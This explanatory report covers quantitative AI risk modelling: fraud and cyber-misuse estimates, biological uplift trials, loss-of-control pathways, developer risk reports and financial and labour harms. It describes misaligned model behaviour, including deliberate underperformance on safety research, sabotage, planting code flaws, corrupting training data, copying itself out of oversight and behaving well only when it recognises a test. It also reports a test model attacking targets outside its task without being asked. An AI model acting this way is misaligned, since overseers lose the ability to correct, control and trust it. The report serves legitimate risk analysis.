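Records of past incidents let analysts check whether a model's predictions match events. Jackson and colleagues point to databases such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker, but describe gaps that make the comparison difficult. Entries often record that something happened but not which tools the people involved used or what the AI system did. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's part in an attack, even when another source has confirmed it. Estimates of damage also vary widely between sources, and developers tend to publicise their successes more than their failures.

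A change in reporting can look like a change in risk. If firms reported 400 thefts last year and 800 this year, thefts may have doubled. But if the share of thefts that firms reported also rose from 20 to 40 per cent, perhaps because insurers began to require it, there were 2,000 thefts in both years.

Analysts can estimate the missing cases if they have two separate lists. Suppose banks recorded 1,800 thefts and the police 700, with 300 on both lists. The banks' list then contains 300 of the police's 700 cases, or 43 per cent. If it contains the same share of all thefts, the total is 1,800 ÷ 0.43, or about 4,200, of which 2,000 are on neither list. That matches the model, in which 60,000 calls with a 7 per cent success rate produce 4,200 thefts. The method assumes that the lists are independent, so the true total is higher if firms that tell their bank are also more likely to tell the police.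 Thefts that firms never notice are missing from both lists.

### Continual estimation

Surveys and trials leave weeks or months between updates. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that would revise its estimate of an AI system's risk after every interaction. It needs no access to the system's internal workings, only to its inputs and outputs and to some means of changing its configuration. The design divides risk into parts for data, hardware and model, each with its own limit, or "budget":

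R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

The software predicts how the AI system will respond, then measures how unexpected the actual response is as −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it had given to that response. It estimates which part of the system best accounts for the difference between the predicted and actual responses, chooses a change to that part and updates its own predictions.

In Banerjee and Raju's example, a clinician asks an AI assistant about taking two medicines together. The software assigns a 96 per cent probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant replies confidently, without a source, that no special monitoring is necessary. The surprise is −ln(0.04), or 3.2, which is above the alert level of 2.5. The software then rates each part of the system by the probability that its hidden risk score is above zero. The ratings are 0.977 for data (limit 0.3), 0.011 for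 hardware (limit 0.2) and 0.036 for the model (limit 0.2). Only data exceeds its limit, so the software blocks a poor-quality source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. The predicted rating for data then falls to about 0.02.

An ordinary alarm would have alerted the operator to a problem without showing which part to change. However, the figures are illustrative, and Banerjee and Raju propose tests of the method rather than reporting results from a working system. One test would degrade the data, restrict the hardware or swap in a weaker model, one at a time, and check whether the right rating changes. Others would measure false alarms and compare the method with no intervention.

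They don't claim the three parts are independent causes, or that behaviour alone can always identify the source of a problem. The basic version has no separate part for human oversight, outside tools or the setting in which people use the system. Converting a rating of 0.977 into an amount of harm would require data on actual outcomes. Their mathematical guarantees also depend on strong assumptions. For example, the limit on how long the software takes to detect a change assumes it already has the correct size of the change, which a real monitor would have to estimate.

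Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that surprise is an imperfect warning sign, because an unusual answer may be harmless and an expected one dangerous. For example, bad advice that an assistant had given since its launch wouldn't be surprising. To recognise such cases, the software would need training records that link behaviour to proven causes. They also note that existing incident databases under-represent the Global South, so the software might perform worse there.

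For phone fraud, a bank could monitor its own voice-checking software this way, but the regulator couldn't do the same for the criminals' tools, because it can't observe their use or change their settings. None of the three parts would cover the clerk's fear of refusing her director either, so the regulator would still need trial calls to measure it.

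## Applied to technical harms: cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control

Banks eventually learn how many thefts took place, so the regulator's analysts can correct their model of phone fraud. Analysts of more technical harms have less data because companies hide many cyber attacks, biological attacks are very rare, and nobody has yet permanently lost control of a powerful AI system. With less data, they can tell a decision maker less about the size of the risk.

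### Nine cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published by SaferAI researchers in December 2025, applies SaferAI's six-step method to cyber attacks. It models nine scenarios, selected from the possible combinations of actor, target and method. The table gives each attacker's level on RAND's scale, from 1 (hobbyists) to 5 (the most capable states). The last column compares the expected yearly loss if attackers use the best AI of October 2025 with the loss if they use none.

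| Attacker's level | Target | Attack | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firms with money or valuable data | Deceptive emails (phishing) | Higher (largest rise) |
| 2 | Firms with money or valuable data | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| 2 | Firms with money or valuable data | Theft of passwords for sale to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Firms with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
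| 3 | Small firms | Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays | Higher |
| 3 | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 5 | Government and defence | Espionage | Lower |

The researchers paired small and large targets to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims.

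Each scenario has the same four factors as the fraud model: attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers used MITRE ATT&CK's 14 categories of attack step, such as getting into a network and causing the final damage. They chose these categories over a detailed tree of attacks on one typical network because a single network wouldn't show how AI affects different ones, there is little data on any particular set-up, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers. With the categories, they needed at most 14 probabilities per scenario. However, an attacker may use the same kind of step several times in one attack, and the expert has to combine all of those uses in one figure.

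The researchers multiply the probabilities as in the event tree, but they also make each one depend on *B*, the AI's score on a benchmark:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here *s₁* to *sₙ* are the steps. Because *B* appears in every term, a better AI can raise the chances of several steps together, which covers one important kind of dependence between them. The model treats each step as a complete success or failure, so it can't represent an intruder who gets in but leaves traces that lead to discovery a week later.

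### From benchmark tasks to dollars

The researchers looked at two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two. Many of the others used multiple-choice questions or had an AI model mark the answers. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Estimators gave figures for several levels of AI capability, each defined by the hardest task the AI could do. Murray and colleagues count a task as one the AI can do only if it succeeds more than nine times in ten.

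Neither benchmark tests whether an AI can deceive people. For phishing, the estimators had to infer an AI's skill at writing persuasive emails from its skill at hacking exercises, so the indicator fits badly in the scenario with the largest rise. The researchers acknowledge this gap. The regulator's analysts could not use the same benchmarks for voice cloning, since a tool that copies voices perfectly would probably fail every hacking exercise.

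The next step turns each estimator's answers into a probability distribution. People asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which can be far from the average if the range extends much further on one side. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers therefore fitted a curve whose average is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert on phone fraud thinks a group will most likely make 200 calls a year but could make anywhere from 20 to 5,000. The mean of her estimate is 970, almost five times her best guess. Analysts who multiplied best guesses together would miss most of the expected loss.

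The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a full set of inputs from one estimator's curves. The results show how uncertain the estimators are about the average yearly loss, but not how likely losses in a single year are to exceed some limit. The researchers say that experts find it hard to account for rare, extreme losses when estimating an average, and suggest modelling those losses separately.

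### What the estimates suggest

With the best AI of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were significantly higher again at a "saturated" level, where an AI can do every task in both benchmarks.

The falls in the other two scenarios need explaining, since skilled attackers can decline to use a tool that doesn't help. Most of the estimates came from simulated experts, whose stated reason was that AI tools might mislead capable attackers or slow them down. The researchers found a second cause in the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. In the phone example, suppose a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 200 calls but gives a range of 100 to 320. The mean drops from 970 to about 203, a fall of 79 per cent, although nobody has claimed that AI reduces the number of calls. The same flaw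 lowers some factors in the scenarios where the total loss rose, so those rises may be too small.

The researchers also asked which of the four factors accounted for the change. They used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result by averaging over every order in which the factors could have changed. When a model multiplies its factors and they all rise, the formula is simple:

a factor's share = ln(its increase) ÷ ln(total increase)

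The extra groups account for 15 per cent of the 14-fold rise in phone fraud losses, the extra calls for 53 per cent and the higher success rate for 32 per cent, whichever change the analysts count first. These percentages describe how much each factor contributed to the 14-fold increase, not its share of the extra dollars lost.

In the cyber scenarios, no factor was consistently the largest contributor. The number of attempts per attacker never was, although it was in the invented fraud example. According to the simulated experts, more attacks would raise the risk of police detection and require infrastructure that AI doesn't supply. Telephone fraudsters may face similar limits, so the regulator's analysts have a reason to check their assumption that AI quadruples the number of calls.

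The paired scenarios showed no clear pattern by target size. With AI, more attackers used ransomware against small firms, but the number targeting large firms barely increased. More attackers targeted large infrastructure sites, especially at the saturated level, but successful attacks increased more at small sites.

### Nine human experts and a warning

Human experts estimated the effects of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists the researchers approached took part, and each had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The simulated experts' probabilities for that scenario were all within 15 per cent of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower.

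Errors of that size compound because the model multiplies three quantities (attackers, attempts and damage). If each were 70 per cent too low, the total would be less than 3 per cent of the correct figure. In the comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as large. If the human experts were right, the estimates in the other eight scenarios may be far too low. But the human answers have weaknesses too. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

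The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions or reading the results as a forecast. They think the models can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which safeguards to develop first. Comparing scenarios is risky because the benchmarks fit some attacks better than others, and the narrow ranges distort some estimates more than others. Comparing two safeguards within one scenario is safer, since an error in the number of attackers, for example, affects both equally.

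Such a comparison would still leave out defenders' use of AI. The researchers held defences fixed because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. If banks or software companies adopt it quickly, the estimated rises will be too large.

### When "current AI" is a year old

The study's estimates for current AI assume a model that scores 55 per cent on Cybench, as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench, as an OpenAI system did. In May 2024 the best-known OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had solved only 12.5 per cent of Cybench, so the abilities of current AI had changed greatly in under a year and a half.

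The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that progress on its cyber tasks was faster than the earlier trend. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach "Critical", the level above "High", for cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

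The researchers designed their models so that an analyst can enter a newer AI's benchmark scores and get a new estimate without asking the experts again. But the scale ends where the benchmarks become saturated. The "Critical" label can't be converted into a point on that scale, because it comes from OpenAI's own assessment of what the AI can do. The label does suggest that the estimates for saturated benchmarks are now a better starting point than those for October 2025.

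The study also assumes that attackers can use the AI without restriction, since criminals could get round the safeguards on the models of the time. OpenAI has limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The SaferAI researchers suggest adding the chance that attackers gain access as a factor. Suppose a tool would raise fraud losses to 14 times the baseline if criminals could use it freely, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they can. Expected losses are then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 14, or 2.3 times the baseline. If the chance is 50 per cent, they are 7.5 times the baseline, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the restrictions hold.

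A later test by the UK institute points to a harm that the four factors can't describe, because the study's first factor is the number of human attackers and this test had none. The testers switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards and gave a pre-release version of Astra tasks in a simulated network. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task through the software they relied on, without being asked, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent.

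### Biological weapons: what one trial measures

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats biological weapons as deliberate human misuse, using the example of AI helping someone design, produce and release a biological agent. He found no credible claims that AI models had suggested a previously unknown way to make a weapon, so their main effect would be to make known steps easier or accessible to more people. He compares this with the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17. Investigators concluded that the attacker had expert knowledge and sophisticated equipment. The worry is that AI might replace some of that knowledge.

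There is therefore a baseline risk without AI from which analysts can estimate uplift, but most of the evidence about it is the absence of attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. Suppose that no biological attack has killed more than 1,000 people in 25 years. If the annual chance of such an attack had been 11 per cent, the probability of going 25 years without one would have been only about 5 per cent, so the true chance was probably lower. The record is much less useful for distinguishing an annual chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, because long periods without an attack are likely in either case.

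Experiments can supply some of what the record lacks. Analysts could write the expected harm as a product, as they did for fraud and cyber attacks:

expected harm = people who try × attempts per person × chance of completing the laboratory work × chance that the remaining steps succeed × harm

A randomised trial published in February 2026 is relevant to the third term. It assigned 153 novices to work on a core sequence of laboratory tasks with or without help from AI models. The completion rate was 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without.

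These results are too imprecise to show whether AI helps novices. If the groups were almost equal in size, the percentages represent 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from cutting the success rate by nearly four-fifths to almost tripling it. The expected harm is proportional to the success rate, so this uncertainty carries over in full to the final estimate.

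The result should still shift an analyst's opinion somewhat. Suppose she initially thought it equally likely that AI makes no difference or that it doubles the success rate. Even if she gives each hypothesis the underlying success rate that best fits the data, the results are about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference. Her confidence in that hypothesis should therefore rise from 50 to about 72 per cent.

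A trial large enough to be fairly sure of detecting a doubling, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many participants as this one. Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by measuring earlier steps, which more people complete. They would need only about 90 people per group to detect a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share completing such a step. But success at an early step is weaker evidence about the whole sequence, since AI might help people start without helping them finish.

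The other terms in the formula remain unmeasured. A trial assigns people to a task, so it can't show whether AI would persuade more people to attempt it in real life. That could matter more than the success rate, as it did in the fraud example. People with some training might also benefit from AI more or less than novices would. Murray and colleagues describe work on the later stages by Righetti and Halstead, who estimate how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would grow if AI enabled a given number of additional science students to make a pathogen. A trial could supply the number of students, but the link from that number to an epidemic is a matter of judgment.

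### Why an old trial dates quickly

The trial used AI models from mid-2025, so even a precise result would have limited relevance to the models of late 2026. Murray and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and produce findings about particular models, which developers soon replace. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

Earlier reviews of the written evidence disagreed too. Chin cites one that found no support for the view that publicly available language models significantly increase biological risk, and a later one that found recent models could give motivated people significant guidance. The reviews may disagree partly because they considered different models. An analyst applying the 2026 trial to a newer model has to decide how far to widen the range, and should widen it mostly upwards, because newer models generally know more and make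 fewer mistakes.

Benchmarks are quicker and cheaper than trials, and the SaferAI researchers would ask experts what success rate a given score implies. A trial could then check those experts' predictions. If they had predicted that models from mid-2025 would multiply novices' success rate by ten, the trial would be a strong reason to doubt their predictions for later models. Jackson and colleagues note that biology also lacks a standard list of steps like MITRE ATT&CK. Two teams may divide the pathway differently, so a trial that measures a step in one team's model may not match any step in the other's.

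### Loss of control has no baseline

Nobody could lose control of an AI system in a world without AI, so all loss-of-control risk is uplift. Saying that AI makes loss of control three times as likely is meaningless, because any multiple of zero is zero.

The SaferAI researchers faced a milder form of this problem when they considered attacks that don't yet occur, such as amateur hackers sabotaging a uranium plant. The baseline number of attackers and attempts would be zero, so an expert estimating the risk with AI would have to choose absolute numbers, which is much harder than estimating how much AI would raise a known figure. For loss of control, every factor has this difficulty. There are no past cases to count, Jackson and colleagues know of no standard list of steps, and "number of attackers" might mean the number of AI models, running copies or tasks that people give them.

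Analysts can use an earlier model in place of the missing baseline. In a 2026 report on its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". This kind of comparison can show whether risk is rising or falling, but not whether the earlier model's risk was acceptable. Small increases from one model to the next can also add up to a large one.

### Sudden and gradual pathways

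Chin doesn't try to estimate the probability of losing control. He maps two pathways from a hazard to a harm:

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI system far more capable than people | AI systems with general abilities |
| Event | The system carries out a plan using weapons and drones | AI replaces human labour |
| Consequence | Human extinction | People lose their autonomy |
| Cause | One system | Many systems and the people who adopt them |
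| Main place for safeguards | Early, by halting development in time | Late, by managing the effects on society |
| Historical comparison | The 1973 military coup in Chile | The 2010 "flash crash" on American stock markets |

The sudden pathway comes from a work of fiction. Chin notes that people who argue for this danger seldom describe the physical steps, because they think catastrophe would be the normal result of building a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. They therefore focus on preventing such a system or giving it the right goals. An analyst who accepts this reasoning needs a good estimate of the first step and can say little about the others. An analyst who doubts it will want to know how a system without a body would obtain weapons, because each further requirement gives people a chance to intervene.

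On the gradual pathway, AI systems become so useful that firms replace their workers, who can no longer afford basic necessities. This can happen without any system disobeying anyone. Because most people want capable AI, Chin considers the hazard itself difficult to act against and puts most of the safeguards downstream, where governments can manage how society adopts AI and ensure that people's needs are met.

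His historical comparisons illustrate how quickly each kind of change might happen, but they don't help to estimate its probability. The Chilean armed forces removed an elected government that had gained votes only six months earlier, and kept power for 17 years. Firms took years to adopt automated trading, which then erased almost $1 trillion in market value within minutes in the flash crash. Prices recovered within half an hour, so the loss was not permanent.

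Chin also rates each risk on seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether it comes from one system or several. Some ratings are hard to defend. He rates the reach of the sudden pathway as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, although the outcome is human extinction. He also rates the competence of the systems on the gradual pathway as "variable" in one place and "competent" in another. The flowcharts are more useful than the ratings because a reader can pick a step and ask what would prevent it.

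### How a developer divides the risk

AI companies have to assess systems they already use, so they need to analyse pathways to smaller and more immediate harms than human extinction. Anthropic began publishing such assessments in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

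In a February 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided this risk into eight pathways, which fall into four pairs:

- **Safety research:** a model deliberately performs below its ability on many safety tasks, or sabotages particular ones.
- **Future models:** it hides weaknesses in code that a later misaligned model could use, or corrupts the data from which later models learn.
- **Escape from oversight:** it copies itself out of the company and operates independently, or keeps running inside the company without permission.
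- **Other institutions:** it sabotages research at other large AI developers, or distorts decisions in major governments.

Another heading covers "other pathways".

These pathways end much earlier than Chin's. Each describes something a model might do that would make a catastrophe more likely, but not how the catastrophe would then happen. This suits a developer, whose staff can look for sabotaged code but can't test for extinction. But the report then needs a separate argument to connect, say, corrupted training data with mass harm, and a reader who wants the total risk has to estimate that connection.

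Most of the eight are closer to Chin's sudden pathway, since a misaligned system causes the harm, but they can still unfold slowly. A model that did slightly poor safety research for two years would leave its developer with weaker safeguards, and no single event would reveal the problem. None of the eight covers his gradual pathway, in which every system may do what its users ask. For example, a developer could pass every test in such a report while its customers replaced their staff with AI.

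### From pathways to claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) organises the assessment around eight claims. It distinguishes known misalignment from undetected misalignment, and divides the undetected kind into "pervasive" misalignment and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It also treats harm from the company's own use of its models separately from harm through customers' use, and reversible threats separately from irreversible ones. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm through customers' use unlikely compared with harm through its own. Six of the eight listed pathways run through the company's own work, which fits that view.

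The choice of safeguard depends on whether the threat is reversible. If a model inserts a flaw into code, staff who read the records the next day can still remove it. If the model sends a copy of itself to an outside computer, finding out the next day may be too late, so the company has to block the action in advance.

Anthropic argues that its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment and from undetected misalignment that depends on context. It calls prevention only "somewhat likely" for undetected pervasive misalignment, so its case there depends more on its claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

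Four arguments support that claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training of the current models, and tests of the models' behaviour. Together they support a stronger conclusion than any one of them does alone, but how much stronger depends on whether they are independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader starts by giving undetected misalignment a 20 per cent chance, and each argument cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. If the arguments are independent, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. If all four would fail for the same reason, for instance because models behave well whenever they recognise a test, they count as one argument and the chance falls only to about 8 per cent.

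Anthropic lists four limitations: models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. All of these would make the real risk higher than the estimate. The report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's model, which raises the circularity problem that Jackson and colleagues describe for simulated experts.

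### Outside reviews

When a company assesses a model it sells, someone else needs to check the assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary safety rules, includes provisions for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access to information. So far the reviewer has mainly been METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

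METR's review of the August report drew on less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers report that it removed nothing and that no conclusion changed. They expect different terms in future. The blogger thezvi summed up the outcome in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can find gaps in its argument, but not test results that the company misread or left out.

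METR's confidence about Opus 4.6 also rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which was evidence from outside Anthropic's report. If a model completes a million tasks and nobody finds any sabotage, the rate of noticeable sabotage is probably below 3 in a million. But a model that misbehaved only when the stakes were high, or only in ways that were hard to notice, could produce the same record. A company also has no such record when it first decides to let a new model work on the company's code, which is where most of the eight pathways begin.

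## Applied to economic and social harms

Many economic and social harms can occur without an attacker or a misaligned model. If thousands of employers each hire slightly fewer junior staff, young people may lose years of experience even though no employer has done anything unusual and every AI system has worked as intended. Analysts can still divide such a harm into parts, but the parts differ from the steps of a cyber attack.

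### Why attack chains fit poorly

Murray and colleagues designed their method, which counts attackers and their attempts, for cyber attacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They do not claim it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption.

Economic and social harms often have no triggering event that an analyst could count. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, 8 per cent of them leave each year, and employers normally replace them all. If AI leads employers to fill only half the vacancies, employment falls by 4 per cent a year and reaches about 81,500 after five years. An analyst counting dismissals would miss this decline because employers dismissed nobody.

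Slow change is also hard to tell from ordinary variation. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the next year's figures show no effect, analysts know to review the model. A predicted fall of 4 per cent a year takes longer to check, and a recession or a change in taxes can hide the fall or cause a similar one.

Economic and social harms also have no equivalent to the number of attackers, because employers, software sellers, AI developers and customers who accept a chatbot all contribute a little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes systemic risks as threats that no single actor intended, with responsibility spread across so many people and systems that the usual ways of holding someone to account don't work well.

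People may also disagree about whether a change is a harm at all. A translator whose fees halve has lost income, but her clients have saved the same amount. Whether society is worse off depends on how the analyst weighs her loss against their gain. The analyst should state this value judgment before estimating anything.

The phone fraud also causes diffuse harm. The estimate of $168 million a year covers only stolen money. Suppose 50,000 firms stop trusting phone calls, and each spends ten extra minutes checking each of 200 payments a year. At $40 an hour, the extra work costs about $67 million, even in a year with no thefts. This cost depends on how worried firms are, and a stricter call-back rule could add to it.

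For economic and social harms, analysts can replace the steps of an attack with links between conditions. A link is a claim that a change in one condition, such as employers' use of AI, changes another, such as the number of junior vacancies. Analysts can test a link by comparing places or groups where the first condition changed with others where it did not. They also need to record which drivers strengthen or weaken the link, because those are possible points of intervention.

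### Finance: shared suppliers and similar trades

Financial crises have features of both kinds of harm. A crash has a date and a cost, but how far it spreads depends on conditions that may have built up for years, such as many banks relying on one supplier.

The table's indicators for monitoring these conditions draw on suggestions in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

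| Channel | How harm could spread | Possible indicator | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared suppliers | One provider fails, and many banks lose a vital service | Critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected ones | Banks may not know their suppliers' suppliers |
| Similar models | Firms receive the same signal and sell together | Firms that use each pre-trained model or data source | Firms can use one model in different ways |
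| Speed | Automated trades set off others before anyone can step in | How far AI acts without human approval in key markets | Practice in calm markets may not last in a crisis |
| Cyber attacks | Attackers break into a supplier or many banks at once | AI-related attacks, and incidents inside firms and at suppliers | Victims may not know whether the attacker used AI |
| Fraud and false news | A faked report starts a run on a bank | Fraud cases that involve generated content, and customer complaints | Many victims can't recognise a fake |

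*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) matches eleven features of AI with five sources of financial crises, including exposure to the same losses, heavy borrowing and a lack of alternative suppliers. It was written for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for dangers to the whole financial system. In the paper's grid, the difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five sources, while the small number of providers and the use of similar models contribute to four each. The grid records only whether a connection exists. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a feature with two connections could be more dangerous than one with four, so counting connections would be a poor way to set priorities.

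If many investment funds use AI agents built on the same few models, a modest fall in prices could turn into a crash. The agents could read the same bad news and recommend the same sale. Prices would fall, and funds that invested with borrowed money would have to sell more to repay their lenders. The faster the agents traded, the less time their managers would have to stop them.

Cecchetti and colleagues describe another way such a crisis could start. People tend to abandon an algorithm quickly once they see it make a mistake, so news of a fault could lead many institutions to drop the same model at once. AI systems also learn from past data, which contain few crises. If institutions rely on the same poor estimate of a rare loss, they may take too much risk together.

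A regulator could use the number of banks using each model to calculate the chance that two banks picked at random use the same one. If 50 of 100 banks use one model, 30 use another and 20 use a third, the chance is 37 per cent. If the banks are spread evenly over ten models, it is 9 per cent. The figure can overstate how similarly banks will behave, because two banks can set different limits on the same model, or understate it, because separate models trained on similar data can behave alike.

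According to the FSB, direct indicators of AI-driven market correlation, such as measures of how models interact or stress test results, are not yet available, and there is little evidence so far that such correlations affect markets. It cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors trade with ChatGPT's help, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT makes them trade alike.

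The data also arrive slowly. In an FSB survey of its members in early 2025, fewer than half of the 28 respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. Firms also classify models inconsistently. After modifying a model they bought, some firms list it as the supplier's and others list it as their own, so two banks that depend equally on suppliers can report different levels of dependence.

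The Bank of England has moved from general concern about AI to examining particular uses. According to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk, but the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), in November it examined what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, and warned that they could amplify price swings and cash shortages.

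Cyber risk has also become more prominent. UK Finance (2026), the British banking trade body, reports that the Bank's July assessment expected the most advanced AI to shorten the time firms have to fix flaws in their software. According to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services later led the Bank to warn financial institutions against relying on one provider of critical software. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 British authorities had not yet used their powers over critical suppliers to the financial system, but the Treasury expected within the year to choose the first firms to be covered.

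The financing of AI is a separate channel for harm. Milliken and Seers report that the companies building the largest data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. These companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion, according to *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, World Journal's Chinese-language account of the Bank of England's November report. Some hedge funds had recently amplified swings in AI shares by cutting their borrowing, with little effect on other markets. After a larger fall in AI shares, investors might have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to cover their losses.

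This can happen without any AI model malfunctioning, so analysts should list the financing of AI separately from its use by banks. The two are still connected, because some of the companies that borrow most also supply banks with computing, and one in financial trouble might cut back its services while markets were falling. In June, members of the FSB were particularly concerned that a combination of shocks could set off several weaknesses at once (FSB, 2026). An analysis that includes only one supplier failure or one market fall in each scenario would miss such combinations.

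### Fewer jobs for young workers

The job loss pathway has four main links, from what AI can do to lasting harm. Some drivers strengthen each link and others weaken it.

| Link | Strengthened by | Weakened by |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do a task, so firms use it for that task | Low prices, AI built into office software | Errors, legal liability |
| Firms use AI, so they hire fewer people | Tasks that AI can finish alone | Cheaper products that sell more, new kinds of work |
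| Firms hire fewer people, so workers are unemployed or earn less | Skills that don't transfer to other jobs | Retraining, growth in other industries |
| Workers are unemployed or earn less, so they suffer lasting harm | Dependence on a job for income, status and purpose | Savings, unemployment benefits |

The offsetting drivers on the second link come from economic research summarised in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025). AI may raise productivity so much that firms need more people for the tasks it can't do, and it may create new tasks, as computers did with technical support. Even so, workers may spend years unemployed or on lower pay while they learn new skills. An analyst therefore has to say whether the question concerns the next three years or the next thirty.

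Evidence on the first link is fairly good. Cecchetti and colleagues report that 13 per cent of non-financial companies in the EU used some form of AI in 2024, up from 8 per cent the year before. The share was above 25 per cent in Denmark and Sweden and below 4 per cent in Greece and Romania. These figures measure use, and a company that uses AI to summarise meetings may still need as many staff.

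The best-known test of the second link is the "Canaries" series by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University. In their August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

A relative gap of this kind can arise with or without unemployment. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs. If 190 of those in exposed jobs become unemployed, employment there falls 19 per cent below that in the other jobs. If 100 of them move to the other jobs instead, the numbers become 900 and 1,100, and the gap is 18 per cent even though nobody is out of work. To estimate harm, analysts would also need to know where the missing workers went and what they now earn.

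The cause is also disputed. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and software companies that had recruited heavily during the pandemic then cut back. Both changes would have hurt young programmers even without AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared chatbot use by workers in Denmark with official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 exposed occupations they studied, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Their data cover an earlier period than the Stanford update, when models were weaker.

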